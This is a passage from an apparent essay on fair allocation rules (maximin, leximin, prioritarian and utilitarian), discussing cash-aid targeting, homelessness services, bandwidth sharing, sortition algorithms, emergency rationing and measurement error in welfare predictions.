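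Phone records offer a cheaper way to screen large numbers of people. Togo had no national register of the poor when its Novissi programme sent cash to people's phones during the COVID-19 pandemic. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict subscribers' poverty from their phone use, as described in *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*, and the programme used it to choose recipients in the country's poorest areas. The model excluded 4% to 21% fewer eligible people than the geographic methods that Togo's government had considered, but it would have excluded 9% to 35% more than methods based on a complete social register, which Togo did not have. Such a model also cannot score people who have no phone.

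*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compares phone data with other methods of choosing the poorest 22,000 of 106,000 households in Bangladesh for $300 transfers. The proxy means test was the most accurate, but the phone model became more cost-effective when a programme had to screen many households for each one it paid. The paper estimates that phone data would be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, based on these results and data on programmes around the world.

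Villagers can also choose the recipients, typically by ranking their neighbours from richest to poorest. In an experiment in 640 Indonesian villages by Alatas and colleagues (2012), community ranking misclassified about 33% of households, judged by consumption, compared with 30% for a proxy means test. Capture by local elites did not seem to explain the difference. The villagers apparently had a different idea of poverty, and they were more satisfied with the results of community ranking. A maximin allocator would have to decide whether such a ranking is a poor estimate of consumption or a better measure of who is worst off.

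### Need and gain in a Kenyan cash programme

The poorest households might not gain the most from cash, even if an agency could identify them. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a large programme in rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, offered money to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages. Each household received about $1,000 in three payments over eight months, equal to three quarters of an average household's yearly spending. Households with thatched roofs in the other villages received nothing and served as a control group.

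The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households, which the researchers surveyed before the programme and again between 9 and 31 months after it was due to start in their village. They used 16 traits of the kind found in proxy means tests to make two predictions for each household:

1. They split the households at random into five parts and set one aside.
2. On the other four parts, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate how much each household would consume per person without the cash.
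3. They trained a causal forest on the same data. Its trees group similar households and compare those that received cash with those that did not, which gives an estimate of each household's gain.
4. They applied both forests to the part they had set aside. The half with the lowest predicted consumption per person counted as the most deprived, and the half with the largest predicted gains as the most impacted.
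5. They repeated this until every household had been classified by forests that had not seen its own results, and then ran the whole procedure 150 times with new splits.

The two halves had surprisingly few households in common. Only 26% of the most deprived half also belonged to the most impacted half, although pure chance would have produced 50%. The table gives actual averages in dollars, adjusted for Kenyan prices:

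| | Most deprived half | Most impacted half |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly consumption per person without the cash | 503 | 911 |
| Gain in the household's yearly consumption | 247 | 405 |
| Assets per person without the cash | 53 | 336 |
| Gain in the household's assets | 154 | 188 |
| Yearly income per person without the cash | 170 | 323 |
| Gain in the household's yearly income | 79 | 94 |

Without the cash, the most deprived half consumed 45% less per person than the most impacted half, but the cash raised consumption 64% more in the most impacted half. This difference in gains, about $160, is less certain than the difference in deprivation. The researchers' preferred 95% interval runs from $268 in favour of the most impacted half to $31 in favour of the most deprived half. The differences in asset and income gains are small enough to be due to chance.

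Household size was the best predictor of both deprivation and gain. The most deprived households had three members on average and the most impacted had six. Dividing the gains by these averages gives about $83 per person in the most deprived half and $67 in the most impacted half. Each person in the most impacted households therefore gained a little less, but twice as many people shared the gain, which matters under utilitarianism but not under leximin.

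The choice of prediction method also matters. Ordinary regression, which agencies have often used for proxy means tests, made it seem that there was hardly any conflict between reaching poor households and achieving very large gains. In a working paper that Haushofer and colleagues released in 2022, it predicted an average gain of $816 for the households that a moderately inequality-averse planner would choose, but their actual gain was $354. With the forests, the planner would choose a different group, whose predicted gain was $325 and whose actual gain was $443.

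### How averse to inequality a planner must be

Haushofer and colleagues weigh deprivation against gain according to a planner's inequality aversion, which they describe using a gamble with an even chance of paying $0 or $100. Someone who values every dollar equally would accept $50 in place of the gamble. The more someone cares about the worse outcome, the less they would accept. People's choices in an earlier laboratory experiment in Nairobi implied a value of about $49. A planner who follows maximin would value the gamble at $0, its worst outcome.

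In the 2022 working paper, a planner who had to choose between the two halves preferred the most deprived one only if they valued the gamble at about $36 to $38 or less. The published article paints a rather different picture. This table shows how many of the households that a planner would ideally choose, judged by consumption, belong to the most deprived half:

| Planner's value for the gamble | 2022 working paper | Published article |
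|---|---|---|
| $50 | 26% | 26% |
| $49 (the Nairobi estimate) | 29% | 54% |
| $41 | 35% | 91% |
| $33 | 36% | 96% |

In the published figures, a planner who values the gamble at $41 would choose nearly the same households as one who looks only at need. The group averages support the revision. The average gain is 1.64 times as large in the most impacted half as in the most deprived half, so choosing the most deprived half is better if a dollar there counts for more than 1.64 times as much. Under the utility function behind the table, that is the case when the planner values the gamble at less than about $48.50, well above the working paper's $36 to $38.

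The published article still concludes that serving people purely by deprivation is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". A value of $41 is more extreme than it may sound, because the gamble involves only $100, while the two halves differ by about $400 in yearly consumption per person. Across that gap, a value of $41 implies that a dollar for the average deprived household counts 21 times as much as a dollar for the average impacted one.

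When the study uses the Atkinson formula with e = 1, 43% of the ideal recipients belong to the most deprived half, and the share rises to 53% at e = 2 and 64% at e = 4. A prioritarian whose e falls in this range would therefore consider both need and gain, and would pass over many of the poorest households. The median e in the English survey was 10.95, though that survey concerned health rather than consumption. At that value, a dollar for the average deprived household would count more than 600 times as much as one for the average impacted household.

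### Where the trade-off may not hold

Hunger is one possible exception. Haushofer and colleagues also used an index of food security, based on questions such as how often people had skipped meals in the past week, and found that the most deprived households gained at least as much as the most impacted. They argue that the index behaves like a per-person measure and so understates the benefit to large households. Total spending on food again rose more in the most impacted half, by $131 compared with $73. But for an agency that aims to prevent anyone from going hungry, a per-person measure seems the right one, and on that measure there is little reason to pass over the poorest.

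The study tested a single large payment and followed households for less than three years, but some of the poorest might need support for longer before they could invest the money. The most deprived half also included more widows than the most impacted half (36% compared with 12%), and Haushofer and colleagues warn that choosing recipients by gain could deepen existing disadvantages. People who face discrimination may gain less from cash because others will not trade with them or lend to them. An algorithm that gives them less aid for that reason would add to the unfairness. The researchers suggest that an agency could direct cash to those who gain most while using other programmes to remove the barriers that hold back the poorest, though this protects the worst-off only if somebody funds those programmes.

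Evidence from other countries is mixed. Premand and Schnitzer (2021) studied a national cash programme in Niger that randomly assigned villages to a proxy means test, community selection or a formula for finding households short of food. Haushofer and colleagues report that the study found no trade-off between deprivation and impact. But all three methods were ways of finding people in need, so the experiment does not show what choosing households by predicted gain would have achieved. In Malawi, village chiefs who distributed farm supplies tended to favour households that would use the supplies more productively than those a proxy means test would have picked. Communities may therefore already consider gain when they select recipients.

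Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared the greatest-need and greatest-gain rules, based on predictions, in five randomised trials. Sharma and Wilder then asked how much extra weight a planner would have to give people at high risk of a bad outcome before the greatest-need rule did better. They expressed this as the weight on someone at the 75th percentile of risk compared with someone at the 25th:

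| Trial | Weight needed to prefer serving by risk |
|---|---|
| Capital grants for very poor families in India | 1 (no extra weight) |
| Remedy for sore throats after surgery | 1 (no extra weight) |
| Acupuncture for chronic headaches | 5.8 |
| Smaller school classes in Tennessee | 12.2 |
| Job training in the United States | None found below 100 |

These figures come from tests in which Sharma and Wilder removed 5% of the data in a way that biased the estimated gains, to imitate the imperfect records agencies usually have. In the Indian trial, the closest of the five to the Kenyan programme, even a utilitarian had no reason to depart from serving the neediest. The models could rarely predict gains well, and choosing people by estimated gain produced a statistically significant improvement only for the Tennessee classes, so this result does not show that the neediest gained most.

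Sharma and Wilder also simulated a much better predictor by letting it see part of each person's actual outcome. Choosing people by gain then produced a clearly higher total in all five trials, and it usually remained better when high-risk people were given moderate extra weight. No real allocator can see outcomes in advance, so this result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. But it suggests that serving the neediest is often a reasonable utilitarian policy only because gains are hard to predict. As prediction improves, utilitarians and defenders of maximin will probably disagree about more cases.

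### Who gets a place in housing

Homelessness services in the United States mostly prioritise the most vulnerable people. Many communities have used a questionnaire to score people on their health, history of homelessness and the dangers they face, and have reserved the most intensive help for those with the highest scores. The developers of the best-known questionnaire, the VI-SPDAT, have since withdrawn it, but communities that replace it still have to decide what a score should measure.

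Suppose there is one place in supported housing for three families, and the other two must stay in a shelter. A model predicts how likely each family is to become homeless again:

| Family | After a shelter | After supported housing | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| E | 60% | 35% | 25 points |
| F | 45% | 25% | 20 points |

The greatest-need rule gives the place to D. Maximin does too, because giving D the place lowers the highest risk from 80% to 75%. The greatest-gain rule gives the place to E. The expected number of families who become homeless again is 1.60 if E gets it, compared with 1.80 if D does.

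Kube, Das and Fowler (2019), in *Allocating Interventions Based on Predicted Outcomes*, made this kind of comparison with records from a large American city. They predicted how likely each household was to return to homelessness after each type of service, then reassigned the households to minimise the total number of returns without adding places to any service. The new assignment substantially reduced predicted returns, but a significant share of households had a higher predicted risk than before, as D does when E gets the place. The reduction is also less certain than one from a randomised trial. Caseworkers may have chosen a service because of something the records omit, such as a violent partner, so part of the effect attributed to the service could be due to that danger.

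Nguyen, Das and Garnett (2021), in *Scarce Societal Resource Allocation and the Price of (Local) Justice*, compared how far two kinds of priority reduce total benefit below the best possible level. One applied leximin to households' outcomes, which puts the neediest first. The other rescaled each household's outcomes to its own range of possibilities before applying leximin, which favours those who would benefit most. They proved limits on the loss under each approach, and the second typically lost much less. With data on homelessness services, the losses were far below the theoretical worst case, so a city may be able to put the neediest first with a smaller loss than the proofs alone would suggest.

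Whether someone returns to homelessness is a narrow measure of welfare, however. It treats a healthy adult who returns to a shelter for a week the same as someone with a serious illness who returns to the street for a year. Someone who dies on the street never reappears in the records, so the measure could count that death as a success. One argument for serving the most vulnerable first is that it takes account of such dangers. An agency could instead include them in its measure of gain, but it would then need to predict deaths and serious harm under each service, and these are much rarer in the data than returns to homelessness.

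A city that always serves the most vulnerable first also learns little about who benefits, because it has no similar unserved people to compare them with. It could instead give the most vulnerable a 90% chance of a place and share the remaining places by lottery among other applicants. Over time, this would show how much each group gains. But some highly vulnerable people would miss out so that the city could learn. A strict follower of maximin would object to that unless the knowledge later helped people at least as badly off.

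### Inferring values from a programme's choices

Agencies seldom state how much they value need compared with gain, but their choices provide some evidence. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a method for inferring these values. Liu, Ling and Lin (2026), in *Who Is Prioritized?*, set it out in a form that gives each household a score:

score = household weight × (1 + β × predicted gain)

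The weight depends on traits such as income and age, and β sets how much gains matter. If a programme has several aims, each has its own gain and β. The method searches for the weights and values of β under which the households the programme served score highest compared with their neighbours.

Suppose β is 0.01 and a programme serves a household that would gain $100 instead of one that would gain $200. Their scores are 2 and 3 times their weights, so the choice makes sense only if the first household's weight is at least 1.5 times the second's. Looking only at who received aid would not reveal these weights. When Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme, they found that it had served indigenous households more often than others. But these households also gained more, and the programme favoured them less than their gains alone would have justified,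 so its choices implied a lower weight for them.

Liu and colleagues used the method to study Dibao, China's minimum income guarantee. They followed 3,102 households that did not receive it in 2017, 265 of which had joined by 2019. They then removed one consideration at a time and refitted the model to see how well it still explained who had joined. Removing the priority for poorer households reduced the model's explanatory power by about 34%, while removing all predicted gains in food consumption and education spending reduced it by only about 4%. Current poverty was therefore much more important than predicted gains, as the programme's legal purpose would suggest.

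However, Liu and colleagues predicted the gains from the same seven household traits that determined the weights. A model that leaves out gains can therefore largely compensate by adjusting the weights, so the small loss does not prove that officials ignored gains. The researchers also found that different settings could select similar shares of poor households but different families. Two allocators could therefore appear equally committed to the poor in an official report even though they would give the money to different families.

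The method can also lead an auditor to mistake an agency's errors for its values. If a proxy means test misses most poor households, the programme will appear to give them little weight, even if its managers want to put the poorest first. To tell whether an agency is trying to follow maximin, an auditor would need to know what information it had when it made each decision.

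## Systems that already maximise the minimum

It is hard to tell from a cash programme's choices whether it puts the worst-off first. In some other systems it is clear, because the designers openly chose maximin or leximin and wrote it into the software. Network engineers use these rules to share capacity, and organisers of citizens' assemblies use them to choose members by lottery.

### Sharing bandwidth and computing power

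Suppose a network link can carry 10 units of traffic a second and three users want 2, 4 and 7. Engineers can find each user's share by a procedure called waterfilling:

1. Raise all three rates together until somebody has everything they asked for. This happens at 2 units each, which uses 6 of the 10.
2. Hold the first user at 2 and keep raising the other two. The link is full when they reach 4 units each.

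The shares are 2, 4 and 4, so only the third user gets less than they wanted. Engineers call this allocation "max-min fair". *Solving Max-Min Fair Resource Allocations Quickly on Large Graphs* (Namyar, Arzani et al., 2023) defines a max-min fair allocation as one in which nobody's share can rise without lowering an equal or smaller one. This is leximin applied to the users' shares.

This fairness doesn't reduce the total that a single link carries, which is 10 units however the users divide them. Users also gain nothing by exaggerating their demands. If the third user asked for 70 units, the shares would still be 2, 4 and 4.

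Max-min fairness can reduce the total traffic a network carries when some traffic crosses several links. Suppose two links in a row can carry 10 units each. One user sends traffic across both, and two others use a different link each. Max-min fairness gives everyone 5 units, for a total of 15. The utilitarian rule would cut off the first user and give the others 10 each, so the max-min total is 25% lower. Proportional fairness, the prioritarian rule with e = 1, gives the first user 3.3 units and the others 6.7 each.

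Operators can also give users different weights, for example to favour a search service over advertising. If search has a weight of 3, advertising has a weight of 1, and both want the whole of a 10-unit link, search gets 7.5 units and advertising gets 2.5. The procedure then gives priority to whoever has least relative to their weight.

Namyar and colleagues developed a faster method for Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the network's allocator has five minutes to respond to each change in demand. Exact methods solve one optimisation problem for the lowest share, another for the next lowest, and so on, which can take too long. In a test on five hours of Azure traffic, an allocator that needed ten minutes was 20% to 60% less fair and 10% to 30% less efficient than one that finished in time, because it divided the network according to old demands.

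The faster method raises a ceiling on everyone's rate in jumps, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, and combines all the steps into a single optimisation. If the capacity in the first example were 9, the exact shares would be 2, 3.5 and 3.5. The faster method might allocate 2, 4 and 3, because it doesn't control how users share capacity between one ceiling and the next. If the ceilings double each time, it guarantees every user between half and twice their exact share. In Azure's live network, it ran 2.4 times as fast as the previous allocator on average, with no loss of fairness or efficiency.

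The same model applies to computing clusters, where jobs compete for processors, memory and graphics chips. A job may need several of these on the same machine, so the allocator has to assign them together.

### Choosing citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of people who discuss a policy question and make recommendations. Two such assemblies in Ireland led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Organisers usually invite thousands of people at random and choose the panel from those who volunteer. But some groups, such as university graduates, volunteer more often, so organisers set quotas to make the panel resemble the population.

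Quotas can make equal chances of selection impossible. Suppose 80 of 100 volunteers are graduates, and a panel of ten must include five graduates and five non-graduates. Whatever method the organisers use, the average chance of selection is 6.25% for graduates and 25% for non-graduates. Real panels have quotas for several traits at once, such as age, gender and education, and even finding one panel that meets them all can be computationally hard.

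Older selection software added people one at a time and tried to avoid breaking a quota later. It controlled nobody's overall chance of selection. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, introduced an algorithm called LEXIMIN that works out the chances before drawing a panel:

1. Start with a few panels that meet the quotas, and find the lottery over them that makes the lowest chance of selection as high as possible.
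2. Search for another valid panel that would allow a fairer lottery, and add it to the list.
3. Repeat until no further panel would help.
4. Hold the lowest chances fixed and raise the next lowest in the same way, and so on.
5. Draw one panel from the final lottery.

Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with the Sortition Foundation's earlier software on data from ten real panels. In nine of them, the earlier software gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. Under LEXIMIN, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of the equal chance everyone would have had without quotas, with a median of 49%. The largest pool had 1,727 volunteers for 110 seats, so each would have had a 6.4% chance without quotas. The lowest chance there was 2.6% under LEXIMIN and at most 0.03% under the earlier software.

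LEXIMIN improved the chances of many volunteers. In the median pool, 46% had a lower chance of being selected under the earlier software than anyone had under LEXIMIN.

By June 2021 the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation, had used LEXIMIN for more than 40 panels, and groups in Belgium, Denmark, Germany and the United States had also adopted it. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) reports that LEXIMIN and closely related algorithms are now widely used.

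Maximin faces little opposition here because raising the lowest chance of selection does not reduce the total. Everyone's chances always add up to the number of seats, so a utilitarian who counts only these chances would rank all the lotteries equally.

### Volunteers who misreport their traits

LEXIMIN does not limit how high the highest chances become, which gives people a reason to lie. Suppose a climate assembly has two seats and must include one graduate and one non-graduate, and one person who is worried about climate change and one who is not. Of 101 volunteers, 98 are worried graduates, and the other three are an unworried graduate, a worried non-graduate and an unworried non-graduate. A worried graduate can serve only with the unworried non-graduate. The only other valid panel pairs the unworried graduate with the worried non-graduate.

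To raise the lowest chance of being selected, LEXIMIN selects the unworried non-graduate 98 times out of 99. Everyone else has a 1 in 99 chance. If one of the worried graduates pretends to be an unworried non-graduate, their chance rises from 1% to 49%.

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) showed that LEXIMIN is highly vulnerable to this kind of lying. It proposed objectives based on Lp norms, which limit how much a liar can gain, and the limit shrinks as the pool of volunteers grows. With p = 2, quadrupling the pool would halve the limit, and with a very large p it would cut the limit to about a quarter.

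At the extreme, this approach amounts to making the highest chance as low as possible. It gives the best protection against lying, but often leaves many volunteers with no chance at all, as Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, point out. Their alternative, Goldilocks, minimises

highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

In the climate example, Goldilocks uses the two kinds of panel equally often. The highest chance of selection falls from 99% to 50%, and the lowest from 1% to 0.5%. A worried graduate who lies has a 33% chance, down from 49%. The incentive to lie is still strong because the type they imitate is so rare. Baharav and Flanigan prove that when the pool contains many volunteers of every type, the possible gain from lying shrinks quickly as the pool grows.

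In tests on real data, Goldilocks usually kept the lowest chance of selection close to the highest value possible and the highest chance close to the lowest value possible. De Azevedo and Gölz's comparison of 47 real lotteries suggests that Goldilocks differs less from LEXIMIN in practice. The average lowest chance was 8.0% under LEXIMIN and 7.7% under Goldilocks, and the average highest chance was 97.5% under LEXIMIN and 95.8% under Goldilocks. Quotas often leave organisers little control over the highest chance, because some volunteers have to be on every valid panel.

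Individual chances also don't determine who serves together. Two volunteers with a 10% chance each might always be selected together or never. LEXIMIN spreads its lottery over relatively few panels, which can create such patterns by accident. De Azevedo and Gölz developed a method that aims for the same individual chances but makes the choice of panel as random as possible. Its panels contained about 10% more distinct combinations of traits. Someone who wants an assembly to hear from many kinds of people therefore has reason to consider more than the lowest individual chance.

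### Classrooms for charter schools

A California law requires school districts to share facilities fairly with charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. In 2014 an official from a large district asked researchers for a provably fair way to assign its unused classrooms. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah (2018), in *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, proposed a lottery that applies leximin to each charter school's chance of getting all the rooms it needs at a site it finds acceptable.

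Suppose a site has four spare rooms, and one charter school needs three and another needs two. A rule that fills as many rooms as possible would always favour the first school, but the second could win by claiming to need all four. Leximin gives each school a one-half chance of getting its rooms. It fills 2.5 rooms on average instead of 3, and the second school gains nothing by exaggerating.

Kurokawa and colleagues prove that no group of schools can misreport its needs in a way that benefits every member. A charter school that lies about which rooms it needs risks getting rooms it can't use, whereas a citizens' assembly volunteer who lies about their education gets the same seat as an honest one. The school lottery also gives each of n schools at least a 1/n chance of getting the rooms it needs, and no school would prefer another's allocation to its own.

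In the proven worst case, leximin fills only a quarter of the rooms that could be filled. In simulations based on the district's data, it filled at least 98% of them on average. Even so, the district ended the collaboration in April 2015 without giving the researchers a reason. Kurokawa and colleagues report that the word "lottery" had put people off and raised legal objections, although many charter schools themselves admit pupils by lottery.

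### Rationing supplies over time

In spring 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency had to ration medical equipment among American states without knowing which would need it next. Serving states in order of request could have left nothing for those where the pandemic peaked later. Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021), in *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, study how to make the lowest fill rate as high as possible, where a fill rate is the share of a state's need that the agency meets. Their rule is:

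shipment = remaining stock × current need / (current need + expected later need)

The agency never ships a state more than it currently needs. Suppose it has 100 ventilators. The first state needs 60, and the agency expects the other two to need 140 between them. It ships 30 (100 × 60/200), a fill rate of 50%. The second state turns out to need 100, and the forecast for the third is now 40. The agency ships 50 (70 × 100/140), which is also a fill rate of 50%, and has 20 left. Those 20 fill 50% of the third state's need if it needs 40, but only 25% if it needs 80.

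The benchmark for the guarantee is the fill rate that every state could get if total need were certain to match the initial forecast, which is 50% here. Manshadi and colleagues prove that the lowest fill rate under their rule averages at least half of this benchmark, however the states' needs are related. The guarantee is stronger with few states. For three states whose expected need is twice the stock, it is two thirds of the benchmark, or an average lowest fill rate of 33%. No other rule can guarantee more. In a single emergency, though, the lowest rate could still be far below that average.

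A simpler policy is to promise every state the same fixed percentage of its need, as the federal government did early in the pandemic. Even with the best percentage, the guarantee can fall to 41% of the benchmark, because the agency doesn't adjust the percentage as it learns more. A fixed percentage can do better when total need is easy to predict. Manshadi and colleagues tested their rule only in simulated pandemics.

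Maximin gives different results when applied to fill rates rather than amounts. If three users who want 2, 4 and 7 units of bandwidth shared 10 units at equal fill rates, each would get 77% of what they want, or 1.5, 3.1 and 5.4 units. The largest user does better than under waterfilling and could gain still more by exaggerating its needs. Manshadi and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the agency can verify needs and that the law punishes false claims.

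### Why maximin suits these cases

| Good | Are the claims similar? | Can the allocator divide it? | What the allocator must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth | Yes, apart from chosen weights | Yes | Each user's rate |
| Assembly seats | Yes | Only as a chance | Each volunteer's chance |
| Classrooms | Yes | Only as a chance | Each school's chance |
| Emergency supplies | Treated as similar per unit of need | Yes | Share of need met |
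| Organs | No, urgency and benefit differ | Only as a chance | Survival with and without a transplant |
| Cash aid | No, poverty and benefit differ | Yes | Each household's poverty |

In the first four rows, the "worst-off" person is whoever gets the smallest share of the good. These systems don't account for how well the volunteers' lives are going, or whether a slow connection matters more to one user than another. The allocator can calculate the shares because it sets them, although it may still depend on people reporting their traits or needs honestly.

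Under these conditions, maximin and its rivals also differ much less in their results. Any prioritarian rule with e above zero would divide the single network link into the same shares of 2, 4 and 4. The popularity of max-min fairness among engineers is therefore weak evidence that absolute priority for the worst-off is right when people gain very different amounts.

Organ allocation fails the first condition most clearly. Giving every patient an equal chance of a kidney would ignore differences in their claims, as it did for the three kidney patients. Putting the sickest first requires forecasts of survival, which are much harder to obtain than the probability of being selected. Kidney exchange comes closer to meeting the condition if patients' claims differ little except in how hard it is to find them a donor. Maximising the lowest chance of a transplant then addresses the disadvantage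 that matters most.

Cash is easy to divide, but poor households do not have equal claims to it. Giving every applicant the same amount would maximise the smallest payment but leave the poorest household the poorest. Applying maximin to living standards instead would again require identifying the poorest households.

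## What happens when welfare is measured wrongly

An allocator has to rely on measurements to help the poorest household or the sickest patient, and this can go wrong in several ways. A measurement may be off by chance, or it may record the wrong thing, such as health spending instead of illness. The designers may give the worse-off too much or too little extra weight. People may also misstate their circumstances to get the resource. These errors affect some allocation rules more than others.

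### Noise in individual readings

Suppose 1,000 people are equally well off at a level of 50, and each person's reading is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the lowest reading will be roughly 34, about 3.2 standard deviations below the true level. A maximin allocator will treat the person with that reading as far worse off than average, when they only have the largest downward error. The problem grows with the population, since the lowest of ten readings is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too low, and the lowest of a million about 4.9.

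Giving a spare unit to the person who appears worst off does no harm, because all 1,000 people have the same claim to it. The harm comes when the allocator takes from others to help that person. Maximin would take a tenth of a unit from each of the other 999 people, about 100 units in all, to raise that person by one. A prioritarian also gives that person too much weight, and more so as the inequality-aversion parameter e rises. A unit for somebody at 34 counts 1.5 times as much as a unit for somebody at 50 when e = 1, 2.2 times as much when e = 2 and 47 times as much when e = 10. A utilitarian counts the two units equally.

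Now suppose that one of the 1,000 really is worse off, at a level of 40. That person has the lowest reading only about 12% of the time. If the allocator looked more closely at the 50 people with the lowest readings, it would include that person about 64% of the time.

An allocator needs much wider ranges around its estimates to be confident about everyone at once than to be confident about one person. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026), which studies allocators that are still learning how much people benefit, divides the permitted risk of error equally among individuals. To be 95% confident that the ranges for 1,000 people are all right, the allocator needs each range to be right 99.995% of the time. If errors are normally distributed, each range must extend about four standard deviations on either side of the estimate, compared with two for one person.

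Choosing the people with the largest predicted gains also tends to select people whose gains were overestimated. If 1,000 people would each gain 10 and the forecasts have a standard deviation of 4, the 100 largest forecasts average about 17, which is about 70% more than those people will actually gain. This may partly explain why ordinary regression overestimated the gains so badly in Haushofer and colleagues' Kenyan study.

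Gains are usually harder to measure than levels, because a gain is the difference between two forecasts with separate errors. Suppose people's true levels have a standard deviation of 10, their true gains have a standard deviation of 3, and each forecast has an independent error of 5. Noise then accounts for 20% of the variation in measured levels but 85% of the variation in measured gains. The fifth of people with the lowest measured levels have true levels averaging 12.5 units below the mean, close to the 14 units expected with perfect data. The fifth with the largest predicted gains benefit by only 1.6 units more than average, compared with 4.2 with perfect data. Noise is worst for maximin when the decision rests on one person's reading, but it can do more damage to the greatest-gain rule than to maximin when an agency serves a large group.

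### How many of the worst-off a forecast finds

Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, consider an agency that wants to find the worst-off share β of a population and can screen a share α. It screens the people with the lowest predicted welfare. If welfare and the forecast errors are normally distributed, and the errors are unrelated to the forecasts, then:

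share of the worst-off found = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); ρ) / β

Here Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on a standard normal distribution with a share α below it. Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ both fall below their cut-offs. The correlation ρ is the square root of R², the share of the variation in welfare that the forecast explains.

Suppose the forecast explains a quarter of the variation (ρ = 0.5), and the agency screens the fifth of people with the lowest forecasts to find the worst-off fifth. Both cut-offs are 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. The probability that a person falls below both is 0.087, and dividing by 0.2 shows that the agency finds about 44% of the worst-off fifth. Screening the same number of people at random would find 20%.

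The forecast can miss people in extreme hardship too. Someone three standard deviations below average, and so worse off than more than 99.8% of the population, still has a 22% chance of not being screened. An agency can improve these results by screening more people or by forecasting better:

| Share screened | R² | Share of the worst-off fifth found |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 44% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 69% |
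| 20% | 0.45 | 54% |

The agency would find another 25% of the target group by screening twice as many people, and another 11% by raising its forecast's R² to 0.45. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues call the ratio of these improvements the prediction-access ratio. It is about 2.4 here, so the agency should screen more people unless that costs more than 2.4 times as much as improving the forecast.

They also compare small, equal increases in α and R². Wider screening helps at least as much as better prediction if R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group makes up 3% to 50% of the population, and the agency screens no more people than it wants to find. Better prediction helps more when the existing forecast is almost useless, or when it is almost perfect and the agency can screen exactly as many people as it wants to find.

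To test these results, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used records of 553,980 periods of unemployment among 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011, and tested its forecasts on people who became unemployed in 2015. The model explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. About 15% of cases lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment. Screening the 10% of cases with the highest predicted risk found 28% of the long-term cases, and screening the top 25% found 56%. For a model that explains 15% of the variation, the formula predicts 23% and 47%, so it somewhat underestimated how well screening worked on these data, which are far from normally distributed.

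To find three quarters of the highest-risk cases, an employment office would have to screen a group larger than the target group by about 25% of all jobseekers. For example, the long-term unemployed make up 15% of jobseekers, so the office would have to screen about 40% to find most of them. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper found between 1% and 8% fewer of the target group than the full model. An office could make up the difference by screening more people, and caseworkers would find the simpler model easier to explain.

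These results apply best when screening somebody unnecessarily does little harm and the agency can expand. A transplant service that assesses more patients still has the same number of kidneys. The formula also counts everyone in the target group equally, so a programme could find most of the worst-off fifth and still miss the worst-off person, who has priority under maximin.

### The wrong variable

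Better forecasts do not help if the allocator is forecasting the wrong thing. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American health systems used to find patients with complex needs. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, patients with risk scores at or above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for an extra-care programme, while those between the 55th and 96th percentiles could join depending on their doctor's advice.

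A score used to select patients for extra help predicted the cost of their care. Because access to care is unequal, less money goes to treating Black patients than equally ill white patients. Black patients at the 97th percentile of the score therefore had 26% more chronic illnesses on average than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

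The researchers then trained a new algorithm on patients' biological data instead of insurance claims. According to PBS's *Widely used algorithm for follow up care in hospitals is racially biased*, the original had failed to account for nearly 50,000 chronic conditions among Black patients. The new version cut that number by 84%, to fewer than 8,000.

Checking the accuracy of the forecasts would not have exposed the problem. As *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out, the models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, so minimax group fairness would have had nothing to correct. The study tests AEquity, a method for choosing which outcome to predict. It compared chronic conditions, avoidable costs and total costs using 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, and showed that a sample this small can reveal which outcome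 introduces the least bias.

Giving more priority to the patients with the highest scores would not have helped either, because some of the sickest patients had scores that were too low. How a wrong measure affects other rules depends on the kind of error. Theorems about rescaling show that leximin's choices stay the same if the measure distorts everyone's level in the same way and preserves their order. An error that affects only some people can change those choices.

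In the kidney example, patient A would live 1 year without a transplant and 3 with one. Suppose a faulty record either adds six years to both figures or multiplies both by eight:

| Error in A's record | Leximin | Utilitarian | Prioritarian, e = 1 | Prioritarian, e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | B and C | B and C | A and B |
| Six years added | B and C | B and C | B and C | B and C |
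| Multiplied by eight | B and C | A and C | B and C | B and C |

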